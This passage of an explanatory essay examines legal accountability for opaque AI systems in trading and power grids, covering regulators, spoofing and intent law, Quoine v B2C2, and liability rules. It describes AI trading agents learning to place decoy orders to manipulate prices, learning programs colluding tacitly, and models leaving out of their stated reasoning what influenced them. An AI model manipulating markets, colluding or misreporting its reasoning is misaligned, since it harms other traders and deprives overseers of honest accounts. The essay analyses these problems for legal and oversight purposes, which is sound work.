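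If the fund were in London and its agent placed orders that misled other traders, the responsible manager would need to show that someone had tested the agent, set limits, monitored what it did and had good grounds for letting it trade. He wouldn't have to explain the model's computation. A year of test results and a record of the checks would help him more than the agent's own explanation of why it placed the orders.

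It is still uncertain how much testing is reasonable for a system that nobody fully understands. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI.

US brokers must have a supervisory system reasonably designed to ensure they comply with the law, and assign qualified people to run it. Since 2017, anyone primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a broker's algorithmic trading strategy has had to register with FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. The rule was written for strategies with a human designer. If a language model agent works out a new strategy each morning, the closest thing to a designer may be the employee who wrote its instructions.

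### What supervisors want to know about opaque systems

On 25 May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI (Mondo Visione, *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit*, 2026). According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the toolkit confirms that firms are responsible for their products and services whether or not they use AI. It treats opacity as raising a system's risk, because it makes the cause of an incident harder to diagnose, but not as grounds for a ban.

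Human involvement is another factor in the risk rating, and the toolkit's four levels fit the systems described earlier:

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | Only recommend, and a person decides what to do | A research assistant that suggests shares to sell |
| Human in the loop | Act if a person approves | Robinhood's own agents in their default setting |
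| Human on the loop | Act unless a person objects | The fund's agent, if a manager had a minute to cancel each order |
| Human out of the loop | Act without anyone's involvement | The invented share sale |

The same summary quotes IOSCO's warning that human overseers tend to over-rely on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. A firm could therefore move up a level on paper without becoming much safer. IOSCO adds that the complexity and opacity of agents make unwanted behaviour harder to detect.

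The toolkit covers record-keeping, but Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* describes it as a set of approaches and metrics for regulators, so it isn't a list of what every firm must log. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) reports that IOSCO is next looking at how firms handle governance, disclosure and record-keeping for AI, which may provide more detail.

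The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 sound practices for AI in June. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that the first four concern organisation-wide governance, including the role of the board and senior management. The practices are consultation proposals and aren't binding.

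*Response to Consultation*, from the Spanish trade body AEPROSER, makes a useful distinction for firms between explainability, which concerns how a model behaves, and "reconstructibility", the ability to recover the chain of data, models, human oversight and responsible people behind one decision. The fund might have an excellent study of how its agent reacts to news but no record of which model version made the sale, or a complete file on the sale but no idea why the agent made it.

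FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 is more concrete. In it, FINRA warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain, and suggests that firms track agents' actions and decisions, restrict what agents can do, and consider where a person should step in. For generative AI in general, FINRA mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version. These are event records, which are part of what replay requires. The report creates no new rules, and a firm could follow every suggestion and still be unable to establish what caused a trade.

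US banking regulators have the longest experience with opaque models. Their 2011 guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made. In April 2026 they replaced it with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance covers a bank's small neural network for pricing bonds but not a language model agent, which is much harder to review.

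### When the law depends on intent

Suppose the fund's agent places orders to buy 50,000 shares at just under $40. Other traders see the apparent demand and the price rises to $40.10. The agent cancels its orders, sells 5,000 shares and makes an extra $500 (5,000 × $0.10). The event record shows all of this to the millisecond.

In US futures markets, spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. For shares, one of the main provisions covers trading that creates a false appearance of activity or moves the price "for the purpose of" inducing others to trade. Prosecutors therefore have to prove a state of mind, which for a company is usually that of someone who works there.

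In the first US criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software whose orders would act like a decoy. Prosecutors also tried the man who had programmed software for Navinder Sarao, the trader charged over the Flash Crash. The jury couldn't agree whether he had knowingly helped Sarao, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019.

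A learning system may place decoy orders that nobody asked for. In a 2020 simulation by the researcher Takanobu Mizuta, an artificial trader learned to manipulate prices because it was profitable, although its builder had not intended this. If the fund's agent did the same, US prosecutors might have a complete record of the orders but be unable to show that anyone intended the manipulation. That wouldn't necessarily protect the fund. Some US fraud rules cover recklessness as well as intent, regulators could punish poor supervision, and a manager who saw the pattern and left the agent running would have known what it was doing.

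Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, liability for manipulation depends mainly on effects. Placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. Criminal penalties, which come from a separate directive, require intent.

| | US spoofing law for futures | EU Market Abuse Regulation |
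|---|---|---|
| What the authority must show | Intent to cancel when placing the order | A false or misleading signal, or the likelihood of one |
| How far the event record goes | It shows a suspicious pattern | It may be enough by itself |
| How an explanation might help | It could supply or refute the intent | It could help the firm justify the orders |

The effects test suits machines better, but under it a firm can be liable for an honest mistake. The firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an officially accepted market practice. If its agent cancelled orders because of real news, the firm would want to prove that the news was the cause.

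Suppose instead that the agent had written "show large bids to lift the price" before placing its orders. The sentence would resemble the emails that helped convict Sarao, but a court would have to decide whose intent it proved. If a manager had read it, it could at least show that the fund had been warned. The absence of such a sentence proves little, because models in the planted-hint experiments often left out what had influenced them.

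### Whose knowledge counts?

A Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, dealt with knowledge rather than intent. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a fixed-rule program. On 19 April 2017, a fault stopped Quoine's software from placing the orders that normally filled the market. With almost no other offers, the exchange's software forced two customers to buy ether from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the usual price. B2C2 received around 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

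Quoine argued in part that the other traders had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Under the relevant law, a contract can be void if one side knew of the other's fundamental mistake. But two programs had made the trades, and no person at B2C2 knew they were happening.

In February 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided by four to one that the programmer's knowledge was what mattered. The programs were deterministic, so they did only what he had written. The court asked what he knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when the program lacked market data. The majority found he hadn't expected that only someone making a mistake would accept that price, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

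The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought this gave too much weight to what a programmer happened to foresee. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a serious error.

The majority's test is hard to apply to the fund's agent, because nobody wrote the rule that led to the sale. An employee wrote "keep risk low", another company trained the model, and the agent read the news that morning. Neither the employee nor the company had a view about selling 5,000 shares at $40. The trial judge had limited his reasoning to deterministic programs and left open how the law should treat a system that could be said to have a mind of its own.

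Mance's test is whether a reasonable trader would have seen that the price was absurd. Anyone could apply it to the event record without knowing what went on inside the machine, so it may prove more useful for AI agents, even though the court rejected it in 2020.

### Collusion with no agreement to find

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a case in which the missing element is an agreement. They simulated a market where several learning programs received private information about an asset's value. A program that trades heavily on this information moves the price and reveals the information. The programs all earn more if they all limit their trading, but each has an incentive to trade more than the others.

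The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to restrain their trading and made profits above the competitive level. The market became less liquid, and prices reflected less of the programs' information.

Dou and his colleagues found two ways this happened. In the first, other trading added little noise to the price, so a program could infer from an unusual price that a rival had traded too aggressively. The program then traded aggressively itself for a while, which cut everyone's profits and discouraged rivals from doing so again.

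Where there was a lot of noise, the programs held back because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose cautious trading always earns 5. Aggressive trading earns 22 half the time and loses 10 the other half, an average of 6. A program starts with the correct estimate of 6 for aggressive trading, and after each attempt it moves halfway towards the latest result:

after a loss: (6 − 10) / 2 = −2

after a gain: (6 + 22) / 2 = 14

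After a gain, the program keeps trading aggressively, so later losses correct the estimate. After a loss, it switches to cautious trading because the 5 for that strategy is more than the −2 it estimates for aggressive trading. It then never tries the aggressive strategy again, so it never corrects the −2, which was too low. If every program learns in this way, they all end up trading cautiously and make more money because of their shared mistake.

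US antitrust law prohibits agreements to restrain trade, but companies that behave alike without agreeing generally don't break it. An investigator could replay every order, read every estimate in each program's memory, and explain exactly why each program held back, yet still find no agreement in the log because none existed. Better traceability wouldn't solve this legal problem, although it might help a regulator argue for a different rule.

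The result comes from a simulated market with simple learning programs that practised for a very long time. Real traders use different methods, data and goals, which may make such cooperation harder to sustain.

### Who answers for the grid

On the North American high-voltage grid, operators who make real-time decisions must hold a certificate from NERC. Its standards require the companies that operate transmission to act, or direct others to act, to keep the grid reliable. If a company breaks a standard, the company, not the operator on duty, can face a penalty of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

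In a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations, NERC treats these tools as support for operators, not replacements. The certified operator remains responsible for the decision. This works well for a tool that summarises outage reports, but less well when a tool proposes a switching action that the operator has a minute to accept and cannot check.

NERC's standards don't cover a local line like the invented feeder, so a US utility would answer to its state regulator and to customers with damaged equipment. It could not transfer the responsibility to its controller in either case, although it might try to recover the cost from the supplier.

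### Damage claims under the EU's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Suppose a feeder controller in Europe pushes the voltage to 1.12 one afternoon and destroys a family's refrigerator and boiler. The family would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

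1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Meter readings and the neighbours' broken appliances might do.
2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the evidence in an easily understandable form.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
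4. If the evidence is still too technical for the family to prove its case without excessive difficulty, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, for example by replaying the decision to show that the controller would have kept the voltage in range if the utility hadn't fed it a faulty sensor reading. An opaque controller can therefore weaken its maker's case in court, whereas under ordinary rules of proof it mostly weakens the victim's.

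The manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has. If it never recorded the readings, it has nothing to disclose, and it is less clear that the presumption in step 3 would apply. The family could still try step 4.

The family may have an even simpler route, because the directive also counts electricity as a product. In a November 2022 case about a power surge in France, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that a distribution company is a producer if it changes the voltage of electricity before supplying it to customers. If courts take the same view under the new directive, the family could claim that the electricity itself was defective at 1.12, and no one would need to explain the controller.

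This directive would not help the fund's clients, because it covers individuals for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. The clients would have to rely on their contract, negligence law or financial law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

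### Can anyone be accountable without an explanation?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour if they can predict and control it, and that nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning. He thought it would be unfair to punish the manufacturer and pointless to punish the machine instead.

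In 2008, Danielle Citron, a US law professor, wrote about government software that cut people's benefits. She argued that people can't properly contest a decision without an audit trail of the facts and rules behind it. Her argument is strong for a family that has lost its benefits, because the family needs to know which fact to dispute. It is weaker for the share sale, because the fund's client mainly wants to know whether the fund was careless and who will cover the loss.

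In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six colleagues argued that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold its owner to account. An organisation could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule in advance and later prove, without revealing the rule, that it had applied the same one to everybody. In a visa lottery, one of their examples, a losing applicant needs to know that the draw was random and that nobody rigged it, but doesn't need to understand the software.

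The fund could do something similar by committing each morning to its model version, instructions and limits. The proof would show that nobody had quietly changed the instructions to favour one client, but not that the instructions were any good. Kroll's approach therefore also needs testing and review of the rule itself.

Strict liability can cover the remaining cases. The owner of a tiger has to pay if it bites someone, and the court doesn't need to know why it bit. Matthias's worry about fairness is weaker here, since the owner chose to keep a tiger and could buy insurance. A fund that profits from an agent nobody understands is in much the same position.

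But strict responsibility only works if someone notices the damage and the defendant can pay for it. If the fund's agent sold at slightly poor prices for years, the clients might never find out. A blackout like the one in 2003 can cost more than many utilities could pay. In the Spanish blackout, many devices disconnected exactly as their settings required, so it isn't obvious whose equipment caused the damage.

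Compensation also doesn't fix the fault that caused a failure. After Knight Capital's losses, engineers could find the unused code on the eighth server and delete it. If a learned controller fails for a reason nobody can identify, the utility can pay every claim and still have the same fault in its other substations. Kroll and his colleagues have the better argument about who should answer for a decision, but preventing another failure usually requires finding out what caused the first.

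### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the passengers.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The records were good enough for investigators to see that the software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her. They also learned that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

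A detailed log can make this outcome more likely, because it shows exactly when a person failed to act. Suppose a control-room tool proposes 200 switching actions in a shift, an operator approves them all, and the last one cuts power to a hospital. The log would show her name and when she clicked, but it might not show that she had 15 seconds for each proposal or that the first 199 had been correct. A fair record would also need to include the time she had, the information on her screen and how often anyone rejected a proposal.

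Records can also reassure people more than they should. A manager who sees thousands of approved actions and passed checks may conclude that the system is safe, even though nobody has looked closely at any of them. An insurer or regulator might make the same mistake if it checks only whether the logs exist.

### Who gets to see the record

The more a record explains, the more useful it is to a competitor or an attacker. This applies to utilities as well as trading firms, since the records of a utility's checks would show how far someone could push the voltage before the filter reacted.

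Firms have resisted giving such material even to regulators. In 2015, the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed that automated traders keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Traders objected that a leak could destroy their business, and one of the CFTC's commissioners also opposed the proposal. The CFTC narrowed it the following year and withdrew it in 2020.

Lawsuits create a similar worry, since a court can order a firm to hand over its records. If an agent's stored reasoning might contain an embarrassing sentence, a cautious lawyer could advise the firm to delete the text as soon as the law allows, or not to store it at all. Rules that presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, such as those in the Product Liability Directive, encourage firms to keep records, but the directive doesn't cover trading losses.
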